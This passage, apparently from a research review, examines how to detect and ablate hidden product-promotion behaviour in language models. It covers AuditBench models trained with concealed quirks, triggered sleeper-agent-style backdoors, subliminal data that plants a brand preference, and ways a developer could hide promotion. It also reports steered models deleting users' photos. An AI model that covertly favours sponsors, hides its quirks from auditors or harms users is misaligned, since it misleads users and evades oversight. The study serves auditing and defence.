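This is a more careful edit than setting the component to zero, since the neutral value comes from the original model and can differ from token to token. The edit made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting. The experiment measured prediction error, not behaviour, so finding out how the edit affects promotion would require applying it to a model that promotes products and counting its recommendations.

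The controls used by Minder and colleagues would be worth copying. Replacing the component along a random direction may have little effect simply because later layers don't use that direction. They therefore took the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens, which is more likely to be a direction the model uses. Replacing the component along these vectors had a larger effect than along purely random ones, but the effect was still close to zero in most cases.

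### Why the traces may be too clear

Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning makes these traces unrealistically strong. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards cake, even at the start of an unrelated text. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no readable trace.

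A company that wanted to hide promotion could therefore scatter a few thousand sponsored recommendations through a large and varied dataset. In some models, mixing also made the intended training less effective, but a developer could compensate with more examples.

A strong trace might not help much with ablation either, because it could represent the topic of the training data. If a retailer trained its assistant entirely on conversations about running shoes, δ would probably point towards running shoes. Cancelling it might make the assistant slightly less likely to bring up running and leave its preference for the retailer's own brand intact.

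The difference also includes everything else that the training changed. Besides behaving strangely, the AuditBench models learned to call themselves PRISM-4 and to avoid confessing. Because of an error in the first version of the KTO data, many of them also learned to write the user's reply after their own answer, which they did in about a fifth of all the transcripts checked. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed the problem and retrained the models, but a difference computed from the faulty versions would have included this habit.

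A less visible side effect of training on invented documents is that models become more likely to treat fictional people and companies as real. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) recreated four of the AuditBench quirks, including self-promotion, and asked the models which people and companies were real. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After training, the average across the four quirks was 53%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

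Invented brand names keep familiarity out of the contrast pairs only if the model treats them as unfamiliar. A model that has started to respond as if made-up companies were real may treat an invented airline like an established one, which could ruin an experiment on brands.

Nutter and colleagues reduced the problem with a method they call grafting. They trained the adapter on the version of the model from before chat training, then added it to the chat version. The probability the model assigned to the Tyrell Corporation being real rose only to 18%, and to Harry Potter being real, 25%. However, the quirks could be weaker with grafting. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average score for showing the quirk was 27.2 out of 100 before training, 42.5 with grafting and 74.6 with ordinary training. Later training to conceal the quirk, which included examples of the behaviour, nearly closed the gap between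 the two methods.

Another way to clean up the difference is to use the other AuditBench models as controls. Suppose δ for the self-promoting model is c + q₁, where c is what all the models learned and q₁ is specific to self-promotion. The average for the thirteen other quirks is then c + (q₂ + … + q₁₄)/13, and subtracting it leaves

q₁ − (q₂ + … + q₁₄)/13

If the q's are perpendicular and equally long, the result of the subtraction has a cosine similarity of √(13/14), or about 0.96, with q₁. But self-promotion probably overlaps with some of the other quirks, such as flattery, so the subtraction would remove part of the self-promotion direction. An investigator with a single suspicious model also has no related models to compare it with.

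### Testing a suspicion with a little training

If the investigator suspects promotion but can't get the model to show it, a small amount of training may help. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small random share of the trainable weights to change, usually 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up easily even with this handicap, while a model that doesn't should struggle. They measured this with the ratio

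R = (behaviour score after training a share of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

They tried it on Qwen3.6-35B, which occasionally claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, R was 0.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. One AuditBench model withholds help from users who might harm animals, and training it to suggest vegan recipes was enough to distinguish it from the original Qwen3-14B. An investigator might therefore detect a preference for one shoe brand using examples that promote another. Kane and colleagues don't know how close the match has to be, and they haven't measured how often the method gives false alarms.

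They did not test it on self-promotion. Before starting, they required each model to show its quirk in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Seven of the 13 models passed, but the self-promoting one didn't, even though the agent had easily found the same quirk in the larger Llama models. Perhaps the smaller model never learned the quirk well, or perhaps the original Qwen's answers contain nearly as much self-praise. In the second case, there would be very little promotion for ablation to remove.

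This method gives a yes-or-no result and doesn't produce a direction. Training could make the promotion visible enough to build contrast pairs, but those pairs would partly capture effects of the investigator's own training examples.

### Recovering a vector from the training data

The investigator may instead have the training data, which may look harmless. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) optimised a vector to make a model give a particular answer, such as "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. They added the vector to the model's activations while it wrote lists of random three-digit numbers, and discarded any output containing anything else. A second copy of the model, trained on 10,000 of these lists, also became more likely to answer "owl".

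They then looked for the vector in the second model. Training had moved its activations along the original vector, mostly in the layers where they had steered the first model. When they subtracted the vector from the first model instead of adding it, the second model's activations generally moved the opposite way.

Morgulis and Hewitt could also recover the vector from the lists of numbers. They froze an unmodified model and trained a single vector to make the model better at predicting the lists. The trained vector closely resembled the original, and adding it on neutral prompts made the model write about the hidden preference. Another language model could then describe that preference.

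A developer could use the same method to spread a brand preference through data that never mentions the brand, so searching the data for its name would find nothing. Recovering the vector would both reveal the preference and provide a direction to ablate. But Morgulis and Hewitt knew there was a single vector to find because they had planted it. If a developer instead trains on ordinary sales conversations, no vector is planted, and the single vector that best predicts those conversations might mostly represent their tone.

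They also report that Blank and colleagues studied preferences that come from a system prompt and spread through number lists in the same way. Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt acts like a single direction that is both necessary and sufficient for the preference to spread. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to cancel a learned preference, but they also argue that preferences spread this way only if a single vector approximates the prompt well, and the result doesn't show how many preferences meet that condition.

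### A vector from one suspicious answer

Sometimes the only evidence is one strange answer that a user happened to save. An investigator can still optimise a vector v so that adding it makes that answer as likely as possible, by minimising

−log P(answer | question, v)

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), cited by Herbster and colleagues, found that vectors optimised on a single example of misaligned behaviour generalise broadly. A vector optimised on one sponsored recommendation might similarly make the model promote products in other conversations.

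With only one example, its incidental features don't average out. If the answer recommends a particular trail shoe to a beginner in three cheerful sentences, the vector may encode the shoe, the sport, the cheerfulness or the length. The investigator also has to check that the model uses v when it promotes something without steering, as with the hundreds of vectors that made a small model write code. This check requires more examples of promotion, though even a few would help. The vector may make them easier to find. The investigator can add it on a range of shopping questions, note which brand the model favours, and then ask about that brand without the vector.

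### Promotion that waits for a trigger

Most of these methods become less reliable if the model promotes a brand only after a trigger, such as a mention of Black Friday. Suppose that training adds a vector c to the activations all the time and a vector s only when the model is promoting. If a share f of the texts contains the trigger, the average difference between the two versions of the model is

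δ = c + f·s

If the trigger appears in one text in a thousand, the average contains only a thousandth of s. Minder and colleagues' method could miss s completely, because they compared activations only at the first five tokens. In a transformer that generates text, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a trigger later in the text can't affect the activations they compared. Ablating δ would then remove c but leave most of s, unless c and s point in similar directions.

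One AuditBench quirk works much like this. The model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped. Three of those tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general questions, in which the user never claims to be an Anthropic researcher. Having the model write the user's messages did help. It invented users who worked at Anthropic, since its training had been full of them, which prompted the agent to test for favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the model had learned the quirk. A model trained to promote shoes on Black Friday might likewise invent shoppers who mention the sales.

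The better honesty vector may also work on triggered behaviour. More than two of the 14 quirks show up only in particular situations. If the 83 to 91% discovery rate weights all the quirks equally, the agent missed at most two entirely, so it found at least one of these situational quirks at least some of the time. But the models in that experiment had read documents describing their quirk, and could have learned from them when it appears. A model that learned only from examples may not be able to describe its own trigger.

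To test their method on triggers, Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One ignored obvious dangers in the user's plans, for instance, and another praised faulty reasoning. None of ten standard attempts to expose the misbehaviour distinguished these models from well-behaved versions. But after the researchers trained 5% of the weights on examples without the trigger, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more than the well-behaved versions did. An investigator could use this method to establish that a model tends to promote something, but not what triggers the promotion.

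If the investigator knows the trigger, a probe may detect when it has taken effect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite probes from 2024 that detect when a sleeper agent, a model with a trained trigger, is about to misbehave. But a probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. Kim and colleagues' backdoor experiments are better evidence about whether the trigger's effect can be cancelled. Their edit stopped the known trigger in some cases and only weakened it in others.

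For a promotion trigger, the experimenter needs to separate the promotion from the words that set it off. The activations after "Black Friday" differ from those after "Tuesday" in any model, including one that promotes nothing. The experimenter can cancel this ordinary difference by measuring it in the original model too:

(trained model with trigger − trained model without it) − (original with trigger − original without it)

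If the trigger's words add t in both versions of the model, the trained model's part of the formula is t + s and the original's is t, so the result is s. The permanent change c also cancels, because the trained model has it both with and without the trigger. This again assumes that the parts simply add together.

The experimenter can then ablate s and compare the model's behavior before and after the edit on the original trigger, paraphrases of it and other shopping occasions. If the edited model no longer promotes shoes when a prompt mentions "Black Friday" but still does when it mentions "the November sales", the edit has only suppressed the promotion.

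## Where cancelling a direction leaves the behaviour in place

Ablating a direction can leave part of a behaviour in place, even on prompts similar to those used to find the direction. This happened in several experiments from 2026, for different reasons, any of which could also apply to ablating a promotion direction.

### Clarifying questions that survived

Jalal-Kamali's ablation of the clarifying-question direction removed more than half of the questions, but 9 remained in the first half of the 100 prompts and 5 in the second. The edit changed the wording of every answer, so it wasn't weak in general. It also removed far more questions than it added. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped producing a question and 2 started to, and in the second half, 18 stopped and none started.

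Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one half and 44 in the other, but it hardly changed how many were questions. This makes the comparison more convincing, because a random edit that left the text untouched might have been too small to matter.

Some of the surviving questions may come from error in estimating the direction. Jalal-Kamali computed it separately from each half of the prompts, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Let d be the direction that unlimited data would give. If the errors in the two halves are independent, each estimate r has a cosine similarity of about √0.82, or 0.91, with d. Ablating r from an activation that extends one unit along d then leaves

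1 − (r·d)² = 1 − 0.82 = 0.18

units along d. Nearly a fifth of the signal would remain even if the behaviour had exactly one direction and the ablation worked perfectly. Under the same assumptions, doubling the number of examples would reduce the remainder to about a tenth. An experimenter who has only fifty recommendations to work with can do this calculation before ablating anything, by splitting them in half and comparing the two directions.

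### A direction with little behaviour to remove

In the clarifying-question experiment, the model showed the behaviour on more than 40% of prompts before the edit. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) ablated a direction in models that barely showed the behaviour they were testing. They found the direction by comparing sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about related things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. It distinguished pain from the other subjects in all 25 models tested, with AUROCs of at least 0.93 on the more natural of two sets of sentences. Adding it made the models write about worthlessness and failure in response to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer.

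They then edited the weights so that the models could no longer write along the direction, and tested them on 100 conversations in which the user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model. In 24 of the 25 models, the answers were essentially unchanged.

Tagliabue and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The unedited models showed no distress that an ablation could have removed. They mostly agreed with the hostile user or said that an AI has no feelings. The experiment therefore shows only that the direction isn't needed for those replies.

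The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest of the chat models. After the edit, it sometimes treated hostility as a joke, which it had never done before. It did so in 17 of 100 answers when the researchers removed the main pain direction, in 6 when they removed a version derived from more rigidly worded sentences, and in 26 when they removed both. Removing a fear direction, a negative-emotion direction or a random direction never had this effect. Removing a direction can therefore change behaviour in ways that researchers would miss if they counted only the original behaviour.

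The same problem would arise if someone ablated a promotion direction in a model that seldom promotes anything. Phi-4-mini, one of the open models that Maier and colleagues tested on flights, recommended the sponsor in 17% of trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate, an experimenter needs about 240 trials with the ablation and 240 without it. For a model that starts at 50%, about 60 of each are enough.

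Tagliabue and colleagues also checked whether the ablation had removed the direction, by measuring the activations' component along it while the model wrote. Editing the weights brought this component to zero at every layer, but several of their run-time edits left some of it in place. Removing a slightly different direction at each layer, for instance, reduced the component by only about 40%. They trust the null results from those edits less, and anyone who finds that promotion survives an ablation should make the same measurement before looking for deeper explanations.

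### A readable direction that wasn't the cause

In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Dahiya and Blondin removed a direction and the unwanted behaviour increased. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the small model Pythia 160M goes through a phase in which it tends to rank the repeated name, "John", above "Mary". At the worst point it ranked the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

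An obvious possible cause of the error was a signal that a name had appeared before. A linear decoder could read this signal from the activation at the second "John", so the researchers subtracted increasing amounts of the decoder's direction there. If the signal had caused the error, accuracy should have risen.

| Multiple of the direction subtracted | Correct name preferred |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% |
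| 0.5 | 29.7% |
| 1 | 29.0% |
| 2 | 27.0% |
| 4 | 23.0% |

Random directions left accuracy roughly unchanged, as did a direction from a decoder trained on shuffled labels. The decoded direction therefore affects the model, but in the opposite way from what the experiment was testing for.

The activation at the second "John" did contribute to the error. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced it in a band of early layers with the activation from a sentence that had a different name in that position, the model on average preferred the correct name. A random vector of the same length worked almost as well. So disturbing the whole activation helped, even though subtracting the one direction they could read from it made the results worse.

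The researchers found that one cause was a set of 21 attention heads, which copied the repeated name from its first mention to the end of the sentence. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages over sentences without a repeated name shifted the model's preference toward the correct name. In a separate test, the improvement was 1.09 on the scale of token scores, compared with at most 0.06 for any of 200 sets of similar heads. When the researchers substituted another name only in what the heads read at the first mention, the heads' outputs favoured that name instead.

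It is unclear why subtracting the "seen before" direction made things worse. Perhaps the model was already using the signal a little to suppress the repeated name, as it does much more strongly later in training. The evidence comes from one small, half-trained model, and the researchers tested the direction on the same prompts they used to fit it.

Researchers looking for a promotion direction could easily make this mistake with a direction that represents "this airline pays us". If some attention heads copy the sponsor's name from the system prompt into the answer, cancelling that direction could stop the model from disclosing the sponsorship without changing its recommendations.

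The effect of an edit can also change with further training. Replacing the activation at the second "John" improved the early model but badly hurt the fully trained one, which used the information there to get the answer right. A company that ablates a direction and then continues to train the model can't assume the edit will still have the same effect.

### Morality, grammar and price

Overlapping directions cause a different problem. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about good and bad deeds and varied their grammar independently. In another set, they mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Human ratings of the sentences' grammar were unrelated to the morality of the deeds, but many open models' ratings were related to it. Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning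 one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It also rated objects as less valuable when they appeared next to a bad deed.

They computed difference-in-means directions for morality, grammar and price and tried to ablate them. Ordinary ablation didn't reliably change the ratings it was supposed to change. They therefore doubled the subtraction:

x′ = x − 2r(r·x)

In the earlier example, where x = (2, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), ordinary ablation reduces the component of x along r from 2 to 0. The doubled version reduces it to −2, which changes x to (−0.4, −2.2, 2).

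Even reversing the morality direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, by subtracting its component twice, left much of the behaviour in place. The correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. One likely reason is that Cho and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, so later layers could recompute what the edit had removed. Doubling the subtraction may have compensated for this, but like strong negative steering, it pushes the activation towards the opposite tendency, which makes the results harder to interpret.

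Reversing the morality direction also changed the other ratings, in this case for the better. The correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. Its ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results probably inflated the 0.55 figure, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

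Recommending a product also involves judging that it is good. If a promotion direction overlaps with the model's representation of quality, cancelling it could change how the model evaluates every product, including unsponsored ones. This might be an improvement if sponsorship had been distorting those judgements. An experimenter can check by having the edited model rate unsponsored products and comparing its ratings with those from independent tests.

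### Causes in parallel and repairs by later layers

Even if an experimenter finds a direction that contributes to promotion, estimates it well and cancels it completely, the model may still promote products because something else contributes too. Ablating single directions left refusal in place for much the same reason.

Dahiya and Blondin found the attention head that did most to favour the correct name in the fully trained Pythia 1B, and replaced its output with its average output. The correct name's average logit lead over the repeated name fell from 3.2 to 1.6, which reduces the odds from about 25 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The model still preferred the correct name on 99% of prompts, so counting only its choices would make the head seem to have almost no effect.

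The flight experiments also count choices. Recording the sponsor's lead in token scores would be useful too, because an ablation that halves the lead has a real effect even if the recommendation stays the same. It would also show when a small reduction in the lead flips many recommendations, which can happen if the options' scores were almost equal.

Parts of a model can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer often made up for some of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. This happens without further training, because the change in the later layer's input changes what it computes. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found the same effect after disabling single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between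 prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

Some of this persistence needs no special mechanism. Dahiya and Blondin, describing work by McDougall and colleagues, note that certain heads lower the score of a token that earlier layers have already favoured. If an experimenter removes the earlier support, such a head lowers the score less. For example, one head in a promoting model might add 3 to a sponsor's score and another source might add 1.5, after which a later head removes a third of the total, leaving 3. Without the first head's contribution, the later head removes a third of 1.5, leaving 1, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3.

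Rushing and Nanda identified another source of repair in the normalisation step before the model computes its token scores. This step rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular components, of sizes 3 and 4, that both favour the sponsor. Dividing by the activation's length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4. If the experimenter cancels the first component, the length falls to 4, so the second component becomes 1. The total would have been 0.8 if the divisor had stayed at 5, so the normalisation restores a third of the loss.

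Ablating a direction at every layer doesn't stop the rescaling or keep later layers from favouring the sponsor along other directions. An experimenter can find out why the behaviour remains by comparing the other components' contributions before and after the edit. If the contributions grew, the model compensated for the edit, and if they stayed the same, those components were already promoting the sponsor.

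### Which behaviours respond to steering

A single failed ablation may just mean that the experimenter chose a difficult behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for patterns across 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each behaviour had a dataset of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Braun usually computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

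The measure of success was the change in the lead of one answer over the other:

effect = (lead of the answer with the behaviour, steered) − (the same lead, unsteered)

If a vector meant to strengthen the behaviour has a negative effect on a prompt, it has weakened the behaviour there. Braun cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that vectors that worked as intended on average often had little effect, or the opposite effect, on particular prompts, and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

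A vector could lower a model's overall rate of promotion and still make it promote more on many prompts. For example, if the effect is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it is negative on 31% of prompts. By contrast, only 2 of the 100 prompts changed in the wrong direction in Jalal-Kamali's ablation.

Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict how well steering works. One is whether the individual differences in activation point the same way. For example, if turning an honest recommendation into a sponsored one changes the activation by (3, 4) for flights and (4, 3) for shoes, the average is (3.5, 3.5), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with it. If the differences are instead (5, 0) and (−3, 4), the average is (1, 2) and both similarities are only 0.45, so a steering vector made from that average fits neither product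 well.

Ablating that second vector turns (5, 0) into (4, −2) and (−3, 4) into (−4, 2). The average difference is now zero, as it must be, but each product keeps 80% of the squared length of its difference. A later layer that processes flights and shoes separately could easily separate the answers that favour the sponsor from those that don't.

Some agreement arises automatically, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Fifty unrelated differences of equal length, all perpendicular to each other, would each have a similarity of 1/√50, or about 0.14, with their average. A similarity of 0.15 from fifty pairs therefore shows almost no agreement beyond this.

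The other predictor is how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the vector. Braun measures this as

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

where the means and variances are those of the examples' positions along the vector. If sponsored answers average 2 units along it and honest ones 0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2 and the groups overlap only moderately. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ is 0.5 and they are mostly mixed together.

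Braun argues that steering is unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Both predictors are consistent with this, although a noisy or badly labelled dataset would also lower them. The results come from one model choosing between two answers, and they concern adding a vector rather than ablating it. Still, both predictors take little compute and can be calculated before any intervention. For promotion, it would be most informative to calculate them separately for each type of product and each form of promotion.

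### Finding the right layer and strength

A direction can be easy to read at a layer where adding it doesn't change the output. Tagliabue and colleagues could best distinguish pain from other subjects late in the network, but the vector there was only about a tenth as long as the activations, too short to have an effect. They intervened at an earlier layer instead, where the vector was about 60% as long. Dahiya and Blondin also found a weaker effect late in a second version of Pythia 160M, where replacing the activation at the repeated name changed the scores by 0.13 in the last quarter of the network, compared with 0.39 to 0.45 in the first three quarters.

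The relation between two concepts can reverse from one layer to another. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between how far sentences extended along the morality direction and how far they extended along the price direction was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle layer. If promotion and product quality were related in this way, the same kind of edit could make the model too harsh on products when applied at one layer and too generous when applied at another.

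The effect is just as sensitive to steering strength. Tagliabue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B a choice between two buttons, one that would delete the user's poems and family photos and one that did nothing. The model never chose deletion without steering, but did so in 75% of trials with the pain vector. At half that strength, most of its choices in experiments of this kind stayed close to normal. At one and a half times the original strength, the vector disrupted the choice as a whole, and the rate of deletion fell from 95% when the delete button was listed second to 40% when it was listed first.

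The flight task also offers two options, so a vector that is too strong could make the model choose by position. If the experimenter randomises the order, choosing by position would push the sponsored rate towards 50%. Qwen3.5-9B starts at 81%, so the drop would look like a substantial success. Reporting the rates separately for each order would show whether the model was choosing by position.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

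Even when a vector works, another method may work better. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well various methods make two Gemma 2 models express a given concept, found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting a concept but much less effective for steering, and sparse autoencoder features weren't competitive at either task.

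This is consistent with the flight experiments, in which one line from the user eliminated most sponsored recommendations. But the benchmark mainly measures how well a method adds a concept, while cancelling promotion means removing one. Other prompts can also counteract a prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained steering vectors on preferred and rejected answers instead of averaging activations. These vectors came considerably closer to matching prompting on the benchmark. When used to suppress a concept, they also withstood attacks that got around a written instruction to avoid it.

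That last result matters if the company that deploys a model controls its system prompt. The company can easily override an instruction against promotion by adding another instruction. An ablation in the weights is harder to override by prompting, though no one has tested this for promotion. A company with access to the weights could also undo the ablation by further training.

### Damage to other abilities

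Several earlier experiments found that cancelling a direction lowered scores on general tests or changed how often a model refused harmful requests. The experiment with the buttons shows that a model can pass a general test and still behave very differently. The pain vector made Qwen 2.5 32B delete family photos, but the model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the vector and 137 without it.

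The vector also doesn't seem to have given the model a preference for harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. In the larger Qwen 2.5 72B, steering lowered accuracy on simple two-option questions from 100% to 76.5%, so part of its strange behaviour may have been confusion.

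Random vectors of the same length also caused some damage. Given the choice to carry out or decline a harmful request, the 32B model carried it out 9% of the time without steering, 41% with random vectors and 60% with the pain vector, so most of the rise had nothing to do with pain. The effects of random vectors also varied widely. When the harmful button came with a promise to relieve the model's pain, 22 of 100 random vectors led to at least as many harmful choices as the pain vector did.

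These figures are for added vectors, and ablation usually moves activations less. They still suggest that a test of product choice would suit a shopping assistant better than a general knowledge exam, since a drop in sponsored recommendations is of little use if the model has become worse at choosing. The experimenter can give the edited model pairs of unsponsored products, one plainly better for the user, and check whether it still chooses the better one.

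### What better methods have gained

One defence of cancelling directions is that many of these failures come from crude vectors, and some evidence supports this. Optimised refusal directions lowered scores on a truthfulness test less than averaged ones did, and training steering vectors on preferences brought their performance closer to that of prompting.

But a more elaborate method can also do worse. Jalal-Kamali tried a direction from a regularised linear fit, a common alternative to the difference in means. It distinguished the two kinds of answer about as well on new prompts, but the versions from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference in means. By the earlier calculation, ablating this direction could leave about 70% of the signal in place. Braun also gained little by changing the prompts used to collect activations. The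 vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours.

Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction also changes activations that show no sign of the behaviour. Choosing the strength separately for each input avoids this problem. The cap on the Assistant Axis did so, and it reduced harmful answers without lowering general ability. But no edit of this kind can correct promotion that doesn't show up along the direction.

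When several directions cause a behaviour in parallel, the most direct remedy is to cancel them all at once. In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, removing both pain directions produced 26 jokes, while removing each alone produced 17 and 6, so their effects roughly added up. Removing independent refusal directions together in the base-sized Gemma 2 2B likewise weakened refusal more than removing any one of them. In the other 24 models, however, removing a whole subspace of pain directions had no more visible effect than removing one. Each additional direction removed may also damage something else, so the results should be compared with those from removing an equal number of random directions.

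Dahiya and Blondin's results suggest editing attention heads instead of subtracting a direction. Their edit to the heads reduced the error that subtracting a direction had made worse. For promotion, the equivalent would be to find the heads that carry a sponsor's name from the system prompt to the recommendation and replace their outputs with averages from conversations without a sponsor. This would only help with sponsors named in the prompt. A preference stored in the weights during training may not pass through those heads.
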